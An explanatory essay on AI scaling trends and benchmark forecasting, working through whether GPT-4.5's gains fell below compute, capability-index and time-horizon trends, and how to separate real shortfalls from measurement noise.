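# Explaining AI Benchmark Gains That Fall Below the Scaling Trend

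## What a scaling trend predicts and what counts as falling short

A scaling trend is a pattern, fitted to past AI models, that predicts how capable a new one will be. Some trends are based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Others are based on release date, which works as long as compute and training methods both improve steadily. Forecasters extend the trend line to predict how next year's model will score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking them. When a new model scores below the line, they have to decide whether something hid the progress or the line no longer describes how models improve. A forecaster who excuses every disappointing score will keep using a broken trend for years, but declaring a plateau after every weak release would mean discarding a trend that still holds.

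### Training compute and prediction error

Most of the models discussed here are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The developer chooses the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the number of training tokens D. Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is then roughly C = 6ND. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

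Researchers measure how poorly a model predicts text by its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. They saw no flattening of the trend at the upper end of their data, but expected it eventually because no model can predict natural text perfectly.

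Their advice on how to spend a bigger budget did not last. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to a training schedule that Kaplan and colleagues had kept the same for every run. Their own formula has three terms:

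L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of text itself. The term in N is the loss added by a model's limited size, and the term in D is the loss added by limited training data. To test the formula, the researchers built Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but about four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks.

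So two models trained with equal compute can perform quite differently, and a trend based on compute implicitly assumes that developers divide it between model size and training data in a particular way. Many developers now deliberately depart from the Chinchilla recipe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule of thumb as 20 training tokens per parameter and describes models trained far past that ratio because a small model costs less to run. Such a model will fall below a line fitted to compute-optimal models even though the scaling relationship hasn't changed.

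### From prediction error to benchmark score

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would lead to better performance on useful language tasks. On the whole it has, but unevenly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how multiple-choice tests are scored, step by step. The calculation starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer, rescales it against the other options, and then awards a mark only if the correct option ranks first. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the initial probability correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, only 40% of questions showed a correlation that strong, and the all-or-nothing mark weakened it further.

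On a multiple-choice question, a model can assign more probability to the correct answer and still score worse, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.08, so it is marked correct. A larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. Its probability for the correct option is twice as high, so its loss on that question is lower, but it is marked wrong.

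Researchers disagree about how much this matters across whole benchmarks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the rest, performance was noisy, stayed flat, jumped suddenly, or got worse with scale at some point. Performance on one task, CommonsenseQA, rose and fell in one laboratory's set-up but improved smoothly in another's. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, however, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran 130 experiments and predicted the accuracy of held-out models with up to 6.7 times more compute. Their average error was about 2 percentage points, although it was nearly 6 on the arithmetic test GSM8K.

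The two results are less opposed than they look. Lourie and colleagues required a straight line after a simple transformation and counted a sudden S-shaped rise as a failure, while the Apple curve can bend that way. Krajewski and colleagues also held the training recipe fixed and dropped runs that scored close to guessing. Similarly, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports other work showing that loss tracks capability well so long as the pretraining data stay the same. That condition rarely holds when forecasters compare one company's new flagship model with last year's, so a smooth loss curve gives them only weak evidence about the gain on any single benchmark.

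### Three trends that forecasters mix up

The simplest scaling trend plots a benchmark score against training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this for models from 2023 and 2024 on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored barely better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. The trend cannot stay linear, because a model at 90% would pass 100% with the next tenfold increase.

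A capability index set against time avoids the fixed test. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which condenses a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here C is the model's capability (no longer compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply the benchmark's scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted all these values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because some models were tested on both easy and hard benchmarks, the benchmarks can be placed on one scale that covers years in which no single one stayed useful. The fit uses neither dates nor compute, so the trend it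 shows over time is not built into the method: frontier capability rises steadily by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer statistical fit and sets the public scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only changes in the index's slope are meaningful. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The index uses each model's best result on a benchmark, after correcting for lucky guesses and known faulty questions. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images, so a model can fall short on one benchmark even when its index rises on trend.

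The remaining trend plots time horizon against calendar time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then runs a model on each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI. It then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and a stricter version uses 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In METR's 2025 data, the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly about every four months from 2024.

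Both trends against time combine the effects of everything that changed over the period. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add roughly 0.3 capability units a year when compute is held fixed, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Forecasters often combine compute and methods into "effective compute", which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If companies stopped enlarging their training runs, yearly progress would slow, but each extra FLOP might still add as much capability as before.

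### Equal steps in capability, unequal steps in score

The ECI formula has a consequence that causes many false alarms. In an invented example, a benchmark has difficulty D = 2 and slope α = 3, and each successive model improves by 0.5 units, a little under a year's progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured.

| Capability C | Score | Gain over previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.7% | – |
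| 1.5 | 18.2% | 13.5 points |
| 2.0 | 50.0% | 31.8 points |
| 2.5 | 81.8% | 31.8 points |
| 3.0 | 95.3% | 13.5 points |
| 3.5 | 98.9% | 3.6 points |

Capability rose by the same amount each time, but a reader who saw only the scores would think progress had collapsed in the last two rows. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* describes the same limitation from the test designer's perspective, explaining that a test with questions of similar difficulty is sensitive in a narrow range of capability, and that mixing difficulties widens the range but adds noise at any given level.

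In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) give a reason why scores should follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. If an answer needs T correct tokens, and each is independently correct with probability e^−L, where L is the loss above its floor, then accuracy is e^−LT. This produces the S-curve because L shrinks as a power of compute. The curve that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to real benchmarks has the same form, which gives the argument some support, although real tokens are hardly independent of one another. Using the exponent from the Chinchilla work, halving the error rate near the top of the curve takes roughly 90 times the compute.

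The time horizon behaves differently because it has no upper limit. In a simple model that Fogelson and colleagues discuss, a task succeeds only if every step does. An AI model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Raising that success rate to 99.5% doubles the horizon to about 138 steps. Ho and colleagues found a matching pattern across real models, in which the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with capability. Their fit explains 85% of the variation, and under it each row of the table above would multiply the horizon by about 6.3.

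Any claim that a model "gained less than expected" needs a unit for the gain. The claim makes most sense in capability units or on another scale where the past trend was a straight line.

### The parts of a shortfall

The shortfall is the expected gain minus the observed gain, given in a stated unit with an uncertainty range. A masking factor is anything that lowers the observed gain while the relation behind the trend still holds, such as faulty test questions, a poor test set-up, or a smaller training run than the trend assumes. The allowance is the part of the shortfall that a forecaster attributes to masking factors, and it also needs an uncertainty range. The remainder is the shortfall minus the allowance.

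Suppose the trend predicted a gain of 0.55 units and a new model gained 0.35. The shortfall is 0.20, with a range of perhaps 0.05 to 0.35. Evidence about the test conditions supports attributing 0.12 of the shortfall to them, give or take 0.075. That leaves 0.08 unexplained, with a range of about −0.09 to 0.25 if the two errors are independent. The central estimate suggests a real slowdown, but the range includes zero.

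A trend break is a lasting change in the relation itself, so that the old slope no longer predicts new results. A one-off drop lowers the level but leaves the slope unchanged. Suppose the frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year and a new model scores 0.25 units below the trend. That one result isn't enough to tell which has happened. If it was a one-off drop, later models improve at the old rate and the gap stays at 0.25, a delay of five or six months. If the slope has fallen to 0.30 units a year, a gap of 0.25 after one year grows to 0.50 after two and 0.75 after three. On the fit by Ho and colleagues, the old time-horizon forecast for year three would be too long by a factor of about 2.5 after a one-off drop and about 16 after the fall in slope.

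Sceptics have long argued that a trend line alone cannot show whether the trend is ending. In 2024 an essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil gave the example of processor clock speeds, which rose for decades until manufacturers decided in the 2000s that further increases were not worth the cost. The earlier data gave no sign that this would happen. The objection is sound, but past data can also fail to reveal a coming acceleration. The same essay suggested that the scaling of language models might already be over, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier's slope nearly doubled from April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Forecasters therefore also need to know what went into the model, what the benchmark can measure and how the testers ran it.

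### Four verdicts and what each does to a forecast

The mildest conclusion is that the shortfall is noise, no larger than measurement error and the ordinary scatter between models would produce. The forecaster then adds the new point to the fit, which barely changes the forecast.

Sometimes a gain falls below the trend because the prediction was wrong. The forecaster may have treated points near the top of an S-curve as equivalent to points from its middle, or assumed the developer used more compute than it did. Much of the argument over OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is about how large its gain should have been. Redoing the calculation corrects the error and doesn't change the trend, but any other forecast based on the same mistake needs correcting too.

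The effect of masking on the forecast depends on its cause. If errors in the benchmark or a clumsy test held the score down, the model is better than its score indicates, so the forecaster keeps the capability forecast and lowers the forecast for that particular score. If the training run was smaller than the trend would predict, the model is weaker, so the forecaster keeps the relation between compute and capability but reconsiders how fast compute will grow.

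If the trend has broken, a forecaster has to replace the old slope with one estimated from a handful of recent models. This makes the forecast more uncertain as well as lower, and changes it most for distant years. A break is the conclusion that deserves the most suspicion, because forecasters reach it partly by ruling out masking factors, and one they hadn't thought of would also leave part of the shortfall unexplained. Tests on later models can help distinguish a break from masking. Meanwhile, a forecaster can assign a probability to each, such as 70% to masking and 30% to a break, and let the long-range forecast reflect both.

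## Work out how large the gain should have been

Before measuring a shortfall, a forecaster has to calculate the gain that the trend predicted. For example, many people called GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, a disappointment without saying how much better than GPT-4 it should have been. The answer depends on which trend they had in mind.

### The "wall" reports and the launch

In November 2024, three news organisations reported within about a week that larger models were improving less than their makers had hoped. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collects the claims. OpenAI employees told The Information that Orion, a model later released as GPT-4.5, improved on its predecessor far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not beat older models at coding. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival, told Reuters that the gains from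 scaling up pre-training had levelled off. (Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training is everything done to it afterwards.) Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that "there is no wall". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, said the field had hit one. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) reported that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the company had seen no deviation from scaling laws. Booth pointed out that hardly anyone in the argument was neutral. Anthropic depended on continued progress, while Sutskever's new company had less computing power than its rivals and would benefit if size stopped mattering. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl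 and Kapoor thought it premature to declare scaling dead. They accepted that several companies had trained larger models and not released them, but technical failures during training would explain this just as well as the models being barely better than GPT-4.

None of these reports gave an expected gain. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth that people he had spoken to at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then. He also recalled that GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 33 months later.

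According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an essay on the economics of training, OpenAI's own video showed how small GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4o was, and GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, a model 50 times cheaper. About six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5. The notes page *gpt 4.5* lists the model at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices it lists for GPT-4o.

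### The gain from compute alone

Ho and colleagues supply what the calculation needs. They relate a model's capability C to its training compute F by

C = k ln F + b

where k is the capability gained for each unit of log compute and b stands for the quality of the training methods. If the methods stay the same, b cancels out, and multiplying compute by a factor r adds k ln r to capability.

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute and little else. The models within each family of Meta's Llama models share data and a training recipe, so the line was fitted separately within three families. The slopes were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, averaging 0.168.

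The essay on pre-training puts GPT-4.5's compute at ten times GPT-4's. Since ln 10 is about 2.30, the predicted gain is 0.168 × 2.30, or 0.39 capability units. The lowest and highest slopes give a range of 0.28 to 0.46. On the scale Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The observed gain of 0.49 is above the predicted range, so GPT-4.5 has no shortfall by this measure.

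### Adding better methods and the passage of time

Training methods also improved in the 1.96 years between GPT-4 (mid-March 2023) and GPT-4.5 (the end of February 2025). Holding k fixed, Ho and colleagues worked out b for each model at the frontier and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year. This means the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold every year, since e^(0.297/0.168) is 5.9. Over 1.96 years, better methods should have added another 0.58 units, for a total of 0.97.

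A forecaster who ignores compute and considers only elapsed time would use the frontier's overall rise of 0.55 units a year and predict a gain of 1.08 units. The expected gains in the table are calculated from estimates published by Ho and colleagues, who did not make any of these predictions for GPT-4.5 themselves.

| What the forecast assumes | Expected gain | Observed gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
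| Ten times the compute, same methods | 0.39 (0.28 to 0.46) | 0.49 | −0.10 (−0.21 to −0.03) |
| Ten times the compute, methods improving at the usual rate | 0.97 (0.56 to 1.38) | 0.49 | 0.48 (0.07 to 0.89) |
| Frontier trend over 1.96 years | 1.08 (0.88 to 1.31) | 0.49 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.82) |

GPT-4.5 is on trend by compute but well below trend by effective compute or by date. The rates in the last two rows come from mostly the same frontier models, so those rows are not independent evidence.

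In the middle row, the estimates of k and of progress in methods are linked, so the range should not pair the lowest k with the slowest progress. When k is low, compute explains less of the past improvement, and better methods must explain more. LLaMA 3.1 has the lowest k, 0.12, and implies the fastest progress in methods, 0.40 units a year. Together, these two values predict a gain of 1.06. LLaMA 2 has the highest k and the slowest progress, 0.26 units a year, and predicts a gain of 0.97. Uncertainty about k therefore hardly changes the combined forecast, and most of the width of the range comes from uncertainty about the pace of methods within each family. But k does affect how much of the gain a forecaster credits to compute and how much to methods, which is what people were arguing about when they asked whether scaling still worked.

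The same arithmetic explains some of the disappointment with GPT-4.5. At a slope of 0.168, the hundredfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 gave a gain of 0.77 units, twice that of a tenfold step. Adding 33 months of better methods brings the total to about 1.6 units. Even if GPT-4.5 had matched the middle row of the table, its gain would have been only about 60% as large as the earlier one people remembered.

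### Where the calculation could be wrong

OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates GPT-4's in three ways. Applying the 6ND rule to a reported 280 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and 13 trillion training tokens gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A calculation from the reported hardware, 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for three months at 33% of their maximum speed, gives about the same. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by 100 gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

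The expected gain for GPT-4.5 is harder to estimate. In a comment quoted in the discussion under Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Vladimir Nesov supposed a training run of three months on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their maximum speed, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 14 times Epoch's central figure for GPT-4, and 7 to 37 times across Epoch's interval. With k at 0.168, the expected gain from compute alone is between 0.32 and 0.61. Varying k as well widens the range to between 0.23 and 0.72. The observed gain of 0.49 is near the middle of that range, so the finding that GPT-4.5 kept pace with its compute still holds, but the surplus of 0.10 is too small to be meaningful.

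It is also unclear what "ten times" refers to. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a discussion quoted in *gpt 4.5* that the team had to train across several clusters of chips and was "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant effective compute, the tenfold step already includes the better methods, and the whole expected gain is 0.39. GPT-4.5 would then have met OpenAI's target, but the target would have been modest, since two years of better methods at the usual rate multiply effective compute more than thirtyfold without extra chips.

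A less obvious problem is that GPT-4, the starting point, was itself ahead of the trend. Ho and colleagues extend their frontier line to about 4.4 units in October 2028. Working back from there at 0.55 a year puts the line at roughly 1.33 in March 2023 and 2.40 in February 2025. GPT-4 scored 1.60, about six months ahead of the line when it came out, so adding two years of average progress to its score sets the expectation too high. GPT-4.5 was about 0.31 units below the line, or nearly seven months behind it, which is roughly half the shortfall in the table's bottom row. Forecasters should generally compare a new model with the fitted line rather than with the last famous model, because famous models tend to be the ones that beat the line.

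The rate of progress also includes gains from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 didn't have. Companies train reasoning models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In the data of Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues' slope for the period before the frontier sped up, 0.35 units a year, is a fairer standard for a model without this training. It predicts a gain of 0.69, which reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

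Their capability estimates support this. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, above every other non-reasoning model in their list of notable systems, including the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.97. But o1 and o3-mini, at their high reasoning settings, were already at 2.28 and 2.29. Customers could buy more capability for far less money, which seems to me a better explanation of GPT-4.5's reception than extra compute failing to produce the expected gain.

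The slope k may change with scale. Meta trained its largest LLaMA 2 model with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so applying that family's slope to GPT-4.5 means extrapolating to more than 200 times as much compute. Only the LLaMA 3.1 generation reached GPT-4's scale, and its slope is the lowest of the three, which could be an early sign of weaker returns at high compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 estimate, although they found no strong reason to exclude it, and they lacked the data to test whether the slope depends on scale. If 0.12 is the right slope for large models, GPT-4.5 did considerably better than its compute alone would predict.

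### A comparison with Llama 3

*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* reaches a similar conclusion without a capability index. In 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, over about eight months. The essay treats their training methods as roughly constant, fits benchmark performance to pre-training compute, and extends the fit to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scores on or above the extrapolated line.

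This tests how well GPT-4.5 performs, whereas the table tests how much it improved on GPT-4. The Llama line already reflects what Meta had learned by 2024, so the result means that GPT-4.5 was about as good as a Llama 3 model of the same compute would have been. That is somewhat reassuring about returns to compute, but less informative about whether methods were still improving at the usual pace.

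The essay reports, however, that the answer barely changes when the prediction starts from GPT-4 and uses effective compute, with methods improving fourfold a year. This conflicts with the shortfall of 0.48 in the table, largely because of the assumed rates. Fourfold annual improvement for 1.96 years, on top of ten times the compute, multiplies effective compute by about 150. At the average slope of 0.168, the predicted gain is 0.84 and the shortfall is 0.35. At the LLaMA 3.1 slope of 0.12, which is closer to what the essay's eight models would show, the predicted gain is 0.60 and the shortfall is 0.11. Estimates of the shortfall between the same two models can therefore differ by a factor of four, depending on the rates assumed.

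The assumption that methods stayed constant may not hold for the Llama 3 models. Epoch AI lists the same training compute for the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, yet they scored 38% and 45% on GPQA Diamond. With standard errors of 3.7 and 2.3 points, that 7-point difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it is more than half the gain Epoch expects from a tenfold increase in compute.

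### The same exercise on one benchmark

Epoch's slope of 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute looks easier to use than a capability index. In Epoch's tests, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 3.3 points. At that slope, a model with ten times the compute should score about 45%.

But GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024, nine months before GPT-4.5 came out, so 45% is a very low target. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 51% with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, gives a higher prediction. If GPT-4.5 used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it had about 5.5 times as much compute, which would add 9 points on Epoch's slope and bring the predicted score to about 60%. The two predictions differ by 15 points even though they use the same slope.

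The predicted gain depends on the starting model because models trained with the same amount of compute can score differently. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with about 10²⁴ FLOP, well above GPT-4, which was nearly a year older and used roughly 20 times as much compute. If a forecaster starts from GPT-4, the prediction reflects its older training methods, and any model made with 2025 methods will probably look like a success. Starting from a recent model is a stricter and better test of whether the latest increase in compute produced the expected gain.

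### Ord's dilemma

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative who writes about scaling, argued in his post that the growth of pre-training compute had stalled and that reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, was a poor replacement. The discussion that followed included a useful disagreement about GPT-4.5. In the quoted comment, Nesov called the model very impressive compared with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and unimpressive only compared with newer models with two years of other improvements.

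Ord didn't accept this. GPT-4 had improved after release because of better post-training, so he asked whether OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 the same treatment. If it had, then most of the gain over the original GPT-4 came from post-training, and ten times the compute added little. If it hadn't, he saw little reason for a company to hold back from improving the most expensive system it had ever built, unless it thought the model wasn't very good. He also argued that if OpenAI declined to turn GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model because it would be too slow or too expensive, then speed and cost are serious drawbacks of larger models.

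Ho and colleagues' capability estimates can be used to quantify the first half of the dilemma. They put GPT-4o at 1.77, which is 0.17 above GPT-4. If OpenAI trained the two with equal compute, better methods account for that 0.17, leaving 0.32 of GPT-4.5's gain for compute to explain, not far below the predicted 0.39. But *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates that the mid-2024 models were probably four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, and they may also have used less compute. If GPT-4o used a quarter as much, its methods must have been worth about 0.40 units, leaving only 0.09 for the extra compute in GPT-4.5. That would support Ord. GPT-4o's training compute is unknown, so the public figures are not enough to show which reading is right.

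A commenter called Peter addressed the other half. He thought OpenAI left GPT-4.5 alone because RL on smaller models was giving better returns, which made them the better place to spend more money. A company can drop a product because it has a cheaper way to improve, even when the product performs exactly as the scaling trend predicted. I find this persuasive, so I take OpenAI's decision as evidence about what the model was worth at its price, and only weak evidence about k. Ord's point about cost still matters to anyone forecasting by date, though, because companies that find large models uneconomic will stop making them larger.

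Peter also asked for an objective benchmark on which GPT-4.5 was off trend. He claimed, without giving a source, that it had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Even if true, a tenfold increase is weak evidence, because near the bottom of an S-curve even ordinary progress multiplies a score several times.

Ord replied that benchmarks are replaced too quickly to settle the matter. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, people needed entirely new tests, and he saw nothing like that with GPT-4.5. He conceded that this evidence was subjective, but didn't think the burden of proof fell mainly on those who saw a smaller jump. He had no reason to think that prediction error had stopped falling on schedule, but he thought the lower error was bringing less practical benefit. He gave the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery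 rhymes, which would keep getting better at predicting its training text without becoming more useful.

That version of the argument is hard to refute, and a capability index is meant to address it. The gain on the index was 0.49 units, compared with the 0.39 predicted from compute, which is evidence against a collapse in practical returns. This evidence is weaker if OpenAI's post-training had become better targeted at benchmarks in the meantime, a concern a reader raised in a comment on the essay on pre-training. The same reader thought the question very hard to answer without the base models, meaning the models after pre-training alone. Testing the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 side by side would give an outsider better evidence than either side of this exchange could offer.

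### How closely compute predicts a score

Even with exact compute figures, the expected gain on a single benchmark would have a wide error range. According to Ho and colleagues, Owen found in a 2024 study that scores roughly follow an S-curve as compute increases, and warned that forecasts are especially poor before the steep part of the curve. The problems that Schaeffer, Lourie and their colleagues found widen the range further.

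The largest recent study is more encouraging, with conditions attached. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered results for about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 newly tested ones on six benchmarks. Instead of the average score at each level of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. Their curve has the form

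q(z) = y₀ + L σ(a + βz)

where z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, L is the height of the rise above it, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI formula. At 10²⁴ FLOP the curve gives 83% on the instruction-following test IFEval and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period still held for models released in the next. It did on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of new models falling below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This gap is called the "coverage error", and it does not measure error in the scores. On mathematics the curve kept moving upwards, so a forecast based on older models was too low. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the coverage error was 2.2 points, against 3.6 for a forecast that ignored compute, so knowing the compute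 helped only modestly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their curves only within the range of compute that the earlier models had covered. GPT-4.5 was probably larger than any model before it, so a forecast for it depends on a part of the curve that nobody has checked.

They also found that base models scored close to the curve for the best post-trained models on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Among base models, a larger one quite often scored lower than a smaller one. A forecaster should therefore expect a model like GPT-4.5, whose main advantage was a large pre-training run, to benefit more on tests of knowledge, and should not be surprised by weak results in mathematics. Pre-training compute was never likely to predict well how it would compare with o3-mini on reasoning problems.

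The size of the prediction error depends on how much changes besides compute. When Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed, their predictions were off by only about 2 points on average. Comparing models from different companies and years, as in the GPQA Diamond example, can shift the prediction by 15 points, even before test noise. A capability index reduces this problem by averaging over many benchmarks, but the gain expected from compute for GPT-4.5 still ranges from 0.23 to 0.72 units. With inputs this uncertain, a shortfall much smaller than half a unit would be hard to detect.

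## Check whether the shortfall is larger than noise

Some gap between a prediction and a result is normal even when the trend holds. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, a model's answers vary from run to run, the fitted line is only an estimate, and individual models scatter around it. Before looking for an explanation, a forecaster should work out how big a gap these factors would produce together.

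### Sampling error in one score

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If they are a random sample of the questions its designers could have written, a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.7 and n = 198, the standard error of a score is 3.3 points. The gain from one model to the next includes the error in both scores. The variances of independent errors add, so the standard error of the gain is √2 times larger, or 4.6 points.

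Suppose the trend predicts a gain of 12 points, Epoch's figure for ten times the compute, and the new model gains 6. The shortfall is 1.3 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about one time in ten even if the trend held exactly. Even if a theory had predicted a 6-point gain in advance, the result would be only 2.3 times as likely under that theory as under the trend. A forecaster who had given a slowdown a 20% chance should therefore raise that to 37% at most.

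Even if progress had really halved, a test this noisy would give a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold only about 37% of the time, so a non-significant result is not a good reason to dismiss the shortfall.

Repeated runs remove only part of the error. With n questions and K runs per question, the variance of the average score is (B + W/K)/n, where B is the variation between questions and W is the variation between runs on the same question. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model had a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, W would be a third of the total variance, B + W. Going from one run to six, the number METR now launches for each task, would then cut the standard error by about 15%, and unlimited runs would cut it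 by only 18%.

The same error in a score can mean a small or a large error in estimated capability, depending on where the score falls on the S-curve. In the toy model from *a benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies an ECI of 176, give or take 4.

An index averages out much of this error, but less of it for models with few results. Epoch AI includes any model with at least four benchmark scores, and some of the intervals are very wide. Qwen3-Max, for instance, scores 143.8 with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The index also uses each model's best result, so a model tested at many settings has more chances of a lucky score than a newly released one.

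### Comparing answers question by question

The figure of 4.6 points treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests. In fact they answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. To use this, count the questions that only the new model answered correctly (b) and those that only the old model answered correctly (c). The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

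√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In an invented example, the trend predicts a gain of 12 points, but the new model gains only 6, getting 139 of the 198 questions right where the old one got 127. If the two models' answers were unrelated, only the new model would be right on about 50 questions (b) and only the old one on about 38 (c). The standard error of the gain would be 4.7 points, so the 6-point shortfall would be 1.3 standard errors. If b is 20 and c is 8, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the same shortfall is 2.3 standard errors.

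However, pairing reduces only the error in the observed gain. If the expected gain of 12 points has a standard error of 3, the combined error is √(2.6² + 3²), or 4.0 points, and the shortfall is back to 1.5 standard errors. Outsiders can make the paired comparison only when the tester publishes results for each question.

Ignoring the pairing can also make a benchmark look less informative than it is. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an essay about METR's measurements, criticizes them because the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously the better model. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR calculates each interval by resampling the tasks separately for each model. Both intervals therefore include uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite, even though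 the two models faced the same ones. Using the same resampled tasks for both models, and recording the ratio of their horizons for each resample, should give a clearer comparison.

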